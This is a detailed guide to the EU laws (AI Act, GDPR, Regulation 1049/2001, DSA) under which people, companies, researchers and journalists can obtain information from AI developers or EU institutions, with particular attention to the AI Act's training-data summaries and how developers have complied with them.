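# Using EU Information Requests to Obtain Disclosure from AI Developers

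## Who can be asked for information about an AI model, and under which law

European Union law gives the public no general right to demand documents from private companies, including those that develop AI models. Someone who wants to know what data a model was trained on, or how it was tested, cannot use an EU freedom of information law to get this from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. The general right of access applies to public bodies. Article 42 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Biskup and Rosch quote in *Recent case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, gives every EU citizen, and every person or company based in a member state, access to the documents of the EU institutions. The Charter contains no equivalent right to documents that companies hold.

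People instead have a handful of narrower rights, spread across four laws. These laws have different purposes (privacy, product safety, open government and the regulation of online platforms), and only the AI Act is specifically about AI. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter for data protection officers, says the general public has "a limited right" to information about some kinds of AI systems. The practical way to find the applicable right is to start with where the information is. The developer may have published it or kept it private, or a public body may have a copy.

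### What developers publish and what they keep

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, whether for a fee or for free, is its developer, which the Act calls the "provider". The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that contains GPT models.

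The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the central provision, requires developers to keep technical documentation on the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Only the summary must be published, so anyone can read it without requesting it.

The developer keeps the technical file, or model documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. It must hand the file over if asked by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also give separate information to downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on its model. Members of the public have no claim on the file. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from both documentation duties if they release the model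 under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption does not cover the training summary.

Many developers organise this paperwork around the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that they can sign to show they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way, so not having signed is not a valid reason to refuse a request.

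The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679), governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Under Article 15, a person can ask any "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, for a copy of their own data and for information on how the organisation uses it. Recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) confirms that people keep all their data protection rights under that Act. An AI system may have two controllers. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* assigns questions about training data to whoever controlled the training, and questions about the finished product to whoever runs it. OpenAI has both roles for ChatGPT, but when a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, the roles usually belong to different organisations.

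The Digital Services Act (DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services that the Commission designates as very large online platforms or search engines to give researchers certain data. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to be designated as a very large search engine, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027, so researchers cannot yet use the DSA to request data from OpenAI.

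### What public bodies hold

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law, gives the public access to documents held by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. It covers every document "drawn up or received by" an institution and in its possession, according to *Article 2 Beneficiaries and scope*, Better Regulation's reprint of the provision. This includes documents the institutions write about AI developers and documents developers send them. The public can therefore request a safety report that a developer has sent to the Commission, though the Commission may still refuse to release it.

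Files at the AI Office fall under the same regulation because the Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* defines it as a "function" of the Commission, so a request for its files is a request to the Commission. National data protection authorities can order a company to produce whatever they need for their work, and some of them must have large files on AI developers by now, but each country's own freedom of information law governs access to those files.

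A company has to answer only those in a particular legal position, such as a person whose data it uses or a business that builds on its model. Requesters have to show that they are in that position, and they get only the information it entitles them to. An access request, for example, gives a person their own data but not the rest of the training set. A person asking a public body, by contrast, doesn't need to give a reason or have any particular interest in the matter. They can request a document about any developer's model, as long as the document exists and the institution has it.

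The drawback is that an institution normally consults the company that supplied a document before releasing it, and can withhold it to protect the company's commercial interests. Article 53 of the AI Act also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to information that authorities obtain under that article, including trade secrets. The Commission may therefore have the exact file a requester wants, but also strong grounds for withholding it.

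### The routes side by side

| Route | Who may ask | Who must answer | What the asker can obtain | Deadline | Is an answer compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training summary (Article 53(1)(d) AI Act) | Anyone; no request needed | Developer | Public summary of training content | Older models: 2 August 2027 | Publication is compulsory |
| Access request (Article 15 GDPR) | A person, about their own data | Controller: the developer, the company running the product, or both | Own personal data and information on its use | One month; two more for complex or numerous requests | Yes, with exceptions |
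| Request for model information (Article 53(1)(b) AI Act) | Downstream providers | Developer | The model's capabilities, limits and technical details | None in the AI Act | Yes, with protection for trade secrets; many open-source models are exempt |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86 AI Act) | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects | The organisation that used the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the AI Act | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
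| Document request (Regulation 1049/2001) | EU citizens, residents and EU-based organisations; institutions may accept others | The EU institution | Existing documents that it wrote or received | 15 working days; 15 more in exceptional cases | A reply is; disclosure depends on the exceptions |
| Vetted researcher's request (Article 40(4) DSA) | Researchers with a national regulator's approval | Very large platform or search engine | Data for research on systemic risks | The regulator sets it in each request | Yes, with exceptions |
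| Public data for research (Article 40(12) DSA) | Researchers who meet the DSA's conditions, including at non-profits | Very large platform or search engine | Data already public on the service | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Regulator's information request (Article 91 AI Act) | The Commission | Developer | Information needed to check compliance | The Commission sets it in each request | Yes; fines for failure |

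Access Info advises in *European Union Principles on Access to Parliament, Council and Commission Documents* that anyone can request documents. That is sound advice in practice, but only EU citizens, EU residents and EU-based organisations have a right to access. The institution can choose whether to grant access to anyone else.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The AI Act applies in stages, so what a requester can expect today depends partly on the age of the model. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that developers placed on the market from that date. The original timetable, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, delayed Article 101, which covers fines for these developers, so the Commission could not enforce their duties for a year.

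Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It does not seem in a hurry to use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a note on the most advanced models, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. A developer that ignores a downstream provider's request could now be fined, but the AI Office will probably talk to it first.

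*Article 111* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The developer of a 2024 model may therefore lawfully have no training summary for it in December 2026.

The revision of the Act in the summer of 2026 did not change these three dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It moved the start date for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment or education (Annex III of the Act) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, so guides from before that summer give the wrong dates for these rules. Developers of generative systems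 that were already on the market also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

Because of the postponement, the right to an explanation in Article 86 will cover few or no decisions until December 2027 at the earliest. The right applies to decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply before then.

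The Omnibus also changed who will collect information. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and for systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both descriptions, so the Commission, rather than a national authority, should hold most of the documents about its compliance with the AI Act. Those documents would be subject to requests under Regulation 1049/2001. The Omnibus also clarified how national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get AI Act documentation. They can request it from the authority that supervises the system, which must obtain it from the company where necessary.

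### Choosing a route: four cases

If a chatbot falsely tells a man that he once went to prison, he should make an access request under the GDPR to the company that runs the chatbot, and to the model's developer if that is a different company. He can ask for the data they hold about him and any available information on where it came from. He does not need the AI Act, which would give him little for this purpose.

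A news publisher that wants to know whether a developer trained a model on its articles has no right of access under the GDPR, because the GDPR protects people. Its reporters could each make a request, since a byline is personal data, but the answers would cover the reporters, not the archive. The place to start is the developer's training summary. *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it is publishing such summaries. A summary describes sources in broad terms, so it may well not show whether a particular article was in the training set. To find that out, the publisher may need to bring a copyright lawsuit and get a court order for disclosure.

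A start-up building a tutoring app on someone else's model is in a stronger position, because it is a downstream provider. Article 53 covers companies that "intend to integrate" a model, so on its wording the start-up can ask before it has built anything. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum it should receive, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its acceptable use policies, its input and output limits, and the type and origin of the training data. If the developer refuses to provide this information, the start-up can report it through a dedicated channel at the AI Office. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced the channel in August. From December 2027, if the app counts as high-risk, for instance because it grades students, the start-up and the developer must also agree in writing on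 the information and technical access the start-up needs.

The journalist has the weakest claim on the developer but can request the widest range of documents. She may want to know what a company told regulators about the dangers of its newest model. The developer can ignore her letter because she has no personal data at stake and is not building a product. She can instead request documents from the Commission, which should have relevant ones because its AI Office has been receiving information from developers of the most advanced models, and holding compliance talks with them, since August 2025. Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to existing documents but does not oblige officials to answer questions, so she will do better to ask for correspondence between the AI Office and a named company over a stated period than to ask whether the model is safe.

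## What developers must publish before anyone asks

The training summary is the only document about a model that the AI Act requires its developer to publish. Reading it before making a request can prevent a wasted letter. If the developer says it trained on its users' conversations, a user has a concrete reason to make a GDPR access request. If it says it ran no web crawler of its own, a website owner should look at public datasets instead. The summary also gives the developer's contact details and, for a company outside the EU, those of its EU representative.

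Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect. Unlike the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, the template is mandatory, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A developer must publish the summary no later than the day it puts the model on the EU market. The summary should appear on the developer's official website, where people can easily see it, and wherever else the developer distributes the model. If the developer keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become the developer of the result only has to describe the data it added. It must name the original model, and a reader may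 need both summaries to learn about all the training data.

### What the template covers

In the first part of the template, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the date the model went on the EU market, which shows whether the 2027 deadline for older models applies. The developer also describes the training data as a whole, including when it last collected data, which languages the data covers, and roughly how much text, image, audio and video it used.

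For text, developers disclose the size of their training data only by ticking one of three broad bands. The lowest band ends at 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the highest starts at 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a July 2026 comparison of eleven models, found Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the highest band, along with SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

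The second part deals with where the data came from, and the required detail varies a lot by source.

**Public datasets** are collections compiled by a third party that anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to every "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A hypothetical company that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name each dataset of more than 300 billion tokens and could describe the others in general terms. The best-known public dataset is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit updates regularly. A developer that uses Common Crawl reports it here and does not have to list the websites in it.

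Developers have to disclose much less about **private datasets**. If a developer bought licences from publishers or other rightsholders, it has to say so and tick the types of data involved, but it does not have to name them or the works. For private data from other sources, such as data brokers, it has to give names only if they are already publicly known.

**Scraped data** is what the developer collected from websites itself or paid someone to collect. The developer must name its crawlers (the programs that visit web pages and copy them), state their purpose, and describe how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner sets rules for crawlers. It must also list the collection period, the types of websites, and the main domains. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can search the site's server logs for it and block the crawler. A log entry proves that the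 crawler visited, but the developer may not have trained on what it copied.

The developer must answer two yes-or-no questions about **user data**: whether it trained on people's interactions with its AI models, and whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If so, it must describe the services. Maynard found that OpenAI and Meta had answered yes about user data, while the open projects Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 had answered no.

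**Synthetic data** is the output of another AI model. If that model is on the market, the developer must name it, so readers can see whether a company trained its model on the output of a competitor's. Developers describe any remaining data, such as material they digitised themselves or examples they paid people to write, under a final "other" heading.

The third part covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The developer must describe how it respected those opt-outs. It must also explain in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

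These requirements apply to every stage of training, including the fine-tuning at the end, but not normally to material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. If a publisher's article turns up in a chatbot's answer, the summary may not cover it, because the chatbot may have found the article through a live web search.

### What developers may leave out

A developer does not have to list individual works or say what share of its training data came from each source. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed books and one that licensed a single photo archive both tick "yes" for licensed data.

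The Commission chose this level of detail deliberately. Recital 107 of the AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and says the Commission should take account of trade secrets. It also says the summary should help people with "legitimate interests" enforce their rights. The Commission's list of these people starts with copyright holders and also includes people whose personal data is involved, researchers, consumers, and companies that build on the model. The Commission decided to require more detail about data that is already public than about data that developers obtained privately. It reasoned that rightsholders who license their data already know about the contracts because they signed them.

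That reasoning works for a publisher, but much less well for a freelance writer whose publisher made the deal. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) is fairly typical of the reaction in the media and creative sectors. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* is more mixed. The think tank, which had proposed its own version of the template, credits the Commission with adopting its list of legitimate interests and covering all stages of training. It objects that the template uses broad ranges instead of the exact figures it wanted for dataset size and composition.

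xAI challenged California's training data law, which requires a similar summary, in court, arguing that it would have to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The trade secret argument is stronger for a successful data mix, which competitors could copy, than for the names of licensors, many of whom have announced their deals in press releases.

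Orr's more basic objection is that even a complete list of sources would not explain why the developer chose them. For example, the public does not know how the big developers' crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language websites. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data disclosure to nutrition labels and argue that current policies often miss their aims because lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which labels work. Orr's objection matters more to someone studying bias, who needs to know how the developer selected its data, than to a publisher, who mostly wants to know whether its website was included.

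### The domain list

The domain list is the part of the summary most likely to answer that publisher's question. If a large company scraped two million domains, for example, it would have to list the 10% from which it took the most content, which is 200,000 domains.

A small or medium-sized company that scraped the same two million domains must list the top 5% of them or the top 1,000, whichever is lower. Five per cent would be 100,000, so it lists 1,000. The cap applies to any such company that scraped more than 20,000 domains. One that scraped 8,000 would list 400.

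Even the large company leaves out the 1.8 million domains that supplied the least content, so its list could cover most of the data and still omit most of the websites. A personal blog or a local newspaper could easily be among those omitted, so its absence from the list doesn't prove that it wasn't scraped. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

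The ranking method is also unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published two weeks after the template, noted that developers could apply the 10% to each type of data separately or to everything together, and that the Commission had not settled how to measure size. The template says only that the list should be representative across types of data. The choice of method could greatly change which sites are listed. A newspaper archive of 100,000 articles at 5 kilobytes each comes to 500 megabytes, less than one high-definition feature film. If a company ranked everything together by file size, video sites would displace newspapers from the list.

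### What developers have published so far

For the first few months, the largest developers published almost nothing using the template. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* in December 2025 that major developers were releasing new models without meeting even the diluted standard. Some companies included a paragraph or two about training data in a model's other documentation.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic check. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works for Mozilla, which funded the study. The researchers looked through search engines, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages, and by 12 January 2026 had found five public summaries of training content, none of them from OpenAI, Google,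 Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

To grade the five, they broke the template into 242 metrics, each covering a single piece of information, such as the developer's name or its contact details. A summary gets 1, 0.5 or 0 on each metric, and important items have more weight. They combined the metrics into two overall scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can obtain the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

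| Model | Organisation | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document was titled "Data Summary" and resembled the template, but it did not mention the AI Act, so Microsoft may not have meant it as a training summary. The company answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

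Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz conclude in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that if small teams can publish a good summary, rich companies can too. OpenAI and Google could surely afford to, but the small teams' summaries scored highly partly because the teams had little to report. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail, and the Apertus and SmolLM3 teams ran no crawlers of their own. A company with crawlers, licences and hundreds of millions of users has more to report and more to lose from reporting it honestly.

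According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond.

Most of the major developers had published something by August, when the Commission could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries as of 7 August and graded 38 of them. The lab judged that another 20 models should have had a summary but didn't. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

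Several of the gaps were in fields that a requester needs. According to the lab, no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the version. Each version is a snapshot from a particular period, so without knowing which one was used, nobody can look up which pages were in it. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from up to a certain month, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter out illegal content in a certain way. Neither statement commits the company to much. xAI's summary for Grok had nothing about removing child sexual abuse material.

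The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Google covered whole families of models in one document, even where it thought the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral did better by publishing separate summaries for related models.

The AI Accountability Lab keeps a running list of summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries, about twice as many as in August, and graded 64 of them. About 72% of the graded summaries have a C or C+ for transparency. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 have a D+ or worse, including all of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best grades still go mostly to small or open projects, such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the list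 now also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

The number of models without a summary has also gone up, from 20 to 46. Google developed 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The increase does not necessarily mean that compliance is getting worse, since developers keep releasing models. The lab also relies on its own judgement of which summaries are missing. For example, it lists the summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing, although its sister model GPT-5.6 Luna has one. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the contents would be identical and the developer names them all. If Sol is a further-trained version of Luna, OpenAI might only have to describe the extra data.

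The grades also need careful interpretation. The researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more, so a developer can comply fully with the law and still lose marks. They also can't check the documents against the training data. A grade of C therefore doesn't prove a breach. A missing crawler name or domain list is more serious, because these fields are compulsory for any developer that trained on data it crawled.

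Euractiv covered the August count under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". The AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply, according to Euractiv reporting cited by the AI Accountability Lab. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it will not check whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

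### Safety frameworks and model reports

The AI Act does not require developers to publish the results of their safety tests. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for companies that signed its safety and security chapter and whose models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. These companies write two kinds of document for the AI Office. A safety framework explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, and what level of risk it considers unacceptable. A model report applies the framework to one model and gives the test results and the company's reasons for releasing it.

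Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A model report's summary must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the protections in place. No summary is necessary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one that has already gone through the risk assessment process. Because of these conditions, a company that has not published a report has not necessarily broken its promise. xAI has accepted these commitments, but Meta has not.

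OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed (the Preparedness Framework, Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Framework, respectively). They also tend to release a "system card" or "model card" with each major model, describing how they tested it. These documents cover much of what the Code calls for, but an outsider can't tell what the companies removed from the AI Office's versions before publication. The AI Accountability Lab's counts don't cover safety documents.

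The published versions also leave out many of the judgements behind the results. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. A journalist who wants to know what a company told regulators should still start with the public versions, because they give the titles and dates of the documents, which she can then request in full from the Commission.

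### A checklist for judging a summary

1. **Is it the right document?** Search for "public summary of training content" or "Article 53(1)(d)" with the company's name, and try its legal and help pages. The AI Accountability Lab's website links to the summaries it has found.
2. **Does it cover the exact model?** Look for the full name and version. If the model is a modified version of another one, read that model's summary too.
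3. **Is it up to date?** Compare the date of the last update with any newer version of the model.
4. **Can you identify the public datasets?** There should be names and links, and for Common Crawl a version or date.
5. **If the developer crawled the web, are the crawlers' names, the collection dates and the domain list there?** Remember that most domains will not be on the list even if it is complete.
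6. **Is there a clear yes or no on user data?** If it is yes, the summary should describe the products that the data came from.
7. **Does the developer commit itself?** "We removed" is a statement that someone can later check. "We may remove" is not.
8. **What is blank?** Note which compulsory fields the developer skipped, and ask about those first.

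## Asking a developer for information under the AI Act

The AI Act gives downstream providers a right to information from the developer of the model they build on. No other private party has such a right. A rightsholder can ask a developer whether it scraped a particular website, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer. Rightsholders can also complain when a developer breaks the copyright commitments in the Code of Practice, and signatories have promised to act on complaints. From December 2027 at the earliest, people who are denied a job or a loan because of a high-risk AI system will be able to demand an explanation from the organisation that used it.

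### Model documentation for downstream providers

The right in Article 53(1)(b) is open to individuals as well as companies. A programmer working alone can qualify if they intend to put a system on the market or into use, but a journalist who only uses a chatbot does not.

The Code of Practice, on the European Commission's website, turns the minimum information required by Annex XII into a Model Documentation Form. Boxes on the form show which items are for downstream providers and which are for the AI Office or national authorities. Companies that signed the Code's transparency chapter can use another format, but they must record all the information listed in the form.

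| Subject | What a downstream provider receives | What only authorities can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the developer and model, release dates, any model it was adapted from | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
| Size | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | The number of parameters to two significant figures (AI Office only) |
| Design | General architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Main design choices and the assumptions behind them |
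| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, technical requirements for integration | Evidence of where and how the developer distributes the model, with links |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages, methods and reasons for the main choices |
| Training data | Types of data, broad origin, how the developer cleaned and processed it | Amount, subject matter, how the developer obtained and selected it, checks for illegal content and bias |
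| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy use |

Annex XII refers to the "number of parameters", but the form gives downstream providers only a range, the highest of which is "more than 1 trillion". A company that needs the actual number could argue that the Act entitles it to more than the form provides. The form contains little more about the origin of training data than ticked boxes for categories such as web crawling and user data, which is less than a decent public training summary contains. The description of how the developer cleaned the data is more useful, since the form recommends up to 300 words for it.

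The form has no field for test results. The start-up with the tutoring app would learn the longest text the model accepts, but not how often the model gets school mathematics wrong in Polish. The start-up has to ask for that separately. Signatories promise to answer additional questions if a downstream provider needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limits, and to comply with the AI Act. The start-up should therefore tie each question to a feature of its app or to a legal duty. "How accurate is the model on lower-secondary mathematics in Polish, which our app will teach?" is harder to refuse than "Please send us your evaluation results".

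Signatories to the Code's transparency chapter should make the standard information available without waiting for a request. They promise to answer additional questions within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The chapter doesn't bind Meta or xAI, which haven't signed it, but both must still provide the Annex XII information for models that the Act's duties already cover.

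A developer can refuse if the requester isn't a downstream provider, if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, or if the model is old enough that the developer has until August 2027 to comply. It can also invoke trade secrets and intellectual property, an argument that is stronger against questions that go beyond Annex XII than against items in it, because the Act treats the annex as a minimum. The developer may also insist on confidentiality before disclosing anything.

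Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If an update breaks its app, the start-up can ask for the earlier documentation and compare it with the current version.

A downstream provider that gets no answer can complain to the Commission but must explain why it qualifies, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It can't complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the developer can gain access to the complaint file, which may well deter a small company that depends on that developer's model.

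Developers send the AI Office the items in the authorities' column only when it asks, and it may ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. A journalist planning a document request therefore shouldn't assume that the Commission has a completed form for every model.

### Asking whether a developer scraped a website

If a training summary's domain list omits a website, the site's owner or anyone else with a legitimate interest can ask the developer whether it scraped protected works from the domain and used them for training. They can cite the notice accompanying the training summary template, in which the European Commission recommends that developers answer such requests. The recommendation sets no deadline or format for the answer. The AI Office can fine a developer for a defective summary, but ignoring a domain query does not breach the Act.

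Developers have a reason not to answer, since a "yes" could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit and a mistaken "no" could be worse. But checking a list of scraped domains should be much easier than searching the training data for a particular article, so a developer that refuses because the work would be excessive should explain why.

The recommendation concerns content that the developer "has scraped", so a company that got a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl could truthfully answer that it did not scrape the newspaper's website. A company that did scrape the site might have discarded everything afterwards. A requester should therefore ask separately about the developer's own crawlers, datasets from other organisations, and use in training. The recommendation works by domain, not by author, so a freelance writer whose work appears on ten websites needs to name all ten.

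Rightsholders have a firmer basis for asking about crawlers. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code's copyright chapter, signatories promise to publish information about their crawlers and how these respond to robots.txt. They must also offer to notify rightsholders automatically of changes, for example through a web feed. If the training summary doesn't name the crawler, a rightsholder can cite this promise as well as the template.

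### Complaints under the copyright chapter

Measure 1.5 requires signatories to name an electronic point of contact for rightsholders and to accept complaints from them. A representative, such as a collecting society (an organisation that manages rights for many authors), can complain on an author's behalf.

The complaint has to allege that the company broke one of its commitments in the copyright chapter. Signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls when crawling, to avoid websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent commercial pirates, to obey robots.txt, and to take proportionate technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content. A novelist could complain, for example, that the company's crawler ignored their robots.txt file on 3 March, but merely asking whether the company trained on their novel would not be enough.

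A complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The company must then act on it diligently, non-arbitrarily and within a reasonable time, unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats one the company has already answered. The Code doesn't define a reasonable time. It also doesn't require the company to reveal what was in its training data, so the company could investigate properly and fix its crawler while telling the rightsholder very little.

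The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected even to this complaint mechanism. It listed the mechanism among "disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit", according to Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Google and Amazon still signed the Code of Practice.

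Creators make nearly the opposite criticism. Du Moulin, one of the critics, complains in Euronews (2025) that the AI Act "only works for the future". A complaint about a developer's current crawling policy does little to help a creator whose work the developer scraped years ago, although ordinary copyright law may still provide a remedy.

### Explanations of decisions made with high-risk systems

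The right in Article 86 is against the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. According to *EU AI Act*, an unofficial online copy of the text, the right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, access to essential services and migration. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help run a power grid.

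The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For instance, an unsuccessful job applicant might learn that software ranked 900 applications, that a recruiter read only the top 50, and that a gap in her work history lowered her ranking. Article 86 would not entitle her to the model's training data or test results.

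Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone it. But until the postponed classification rules start to apply, a deployer can reply that its system is not classified as high-risk. Even after that, the deployer and the person requesting information may disagree about whether the system is high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and must finish them by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

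People who don't know that an organisation used AI are unlikely to request an explanation. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports that this duty also has a grace period. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right to an explanation. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, and the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions.

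The first lawsuits over Article 86 came well before it applied. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court sent 17 questions to the EU Court of Justice in a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer who had not paid his bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the customer argues the company's automatic calculation of charges falls under Article 86. One of the questions is whether a court can demand the source code and algorithm, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Another case, C-245/25, concerns whether an expert's check of an automated result satisfies the right to an explanation, according to EU Law Radar.

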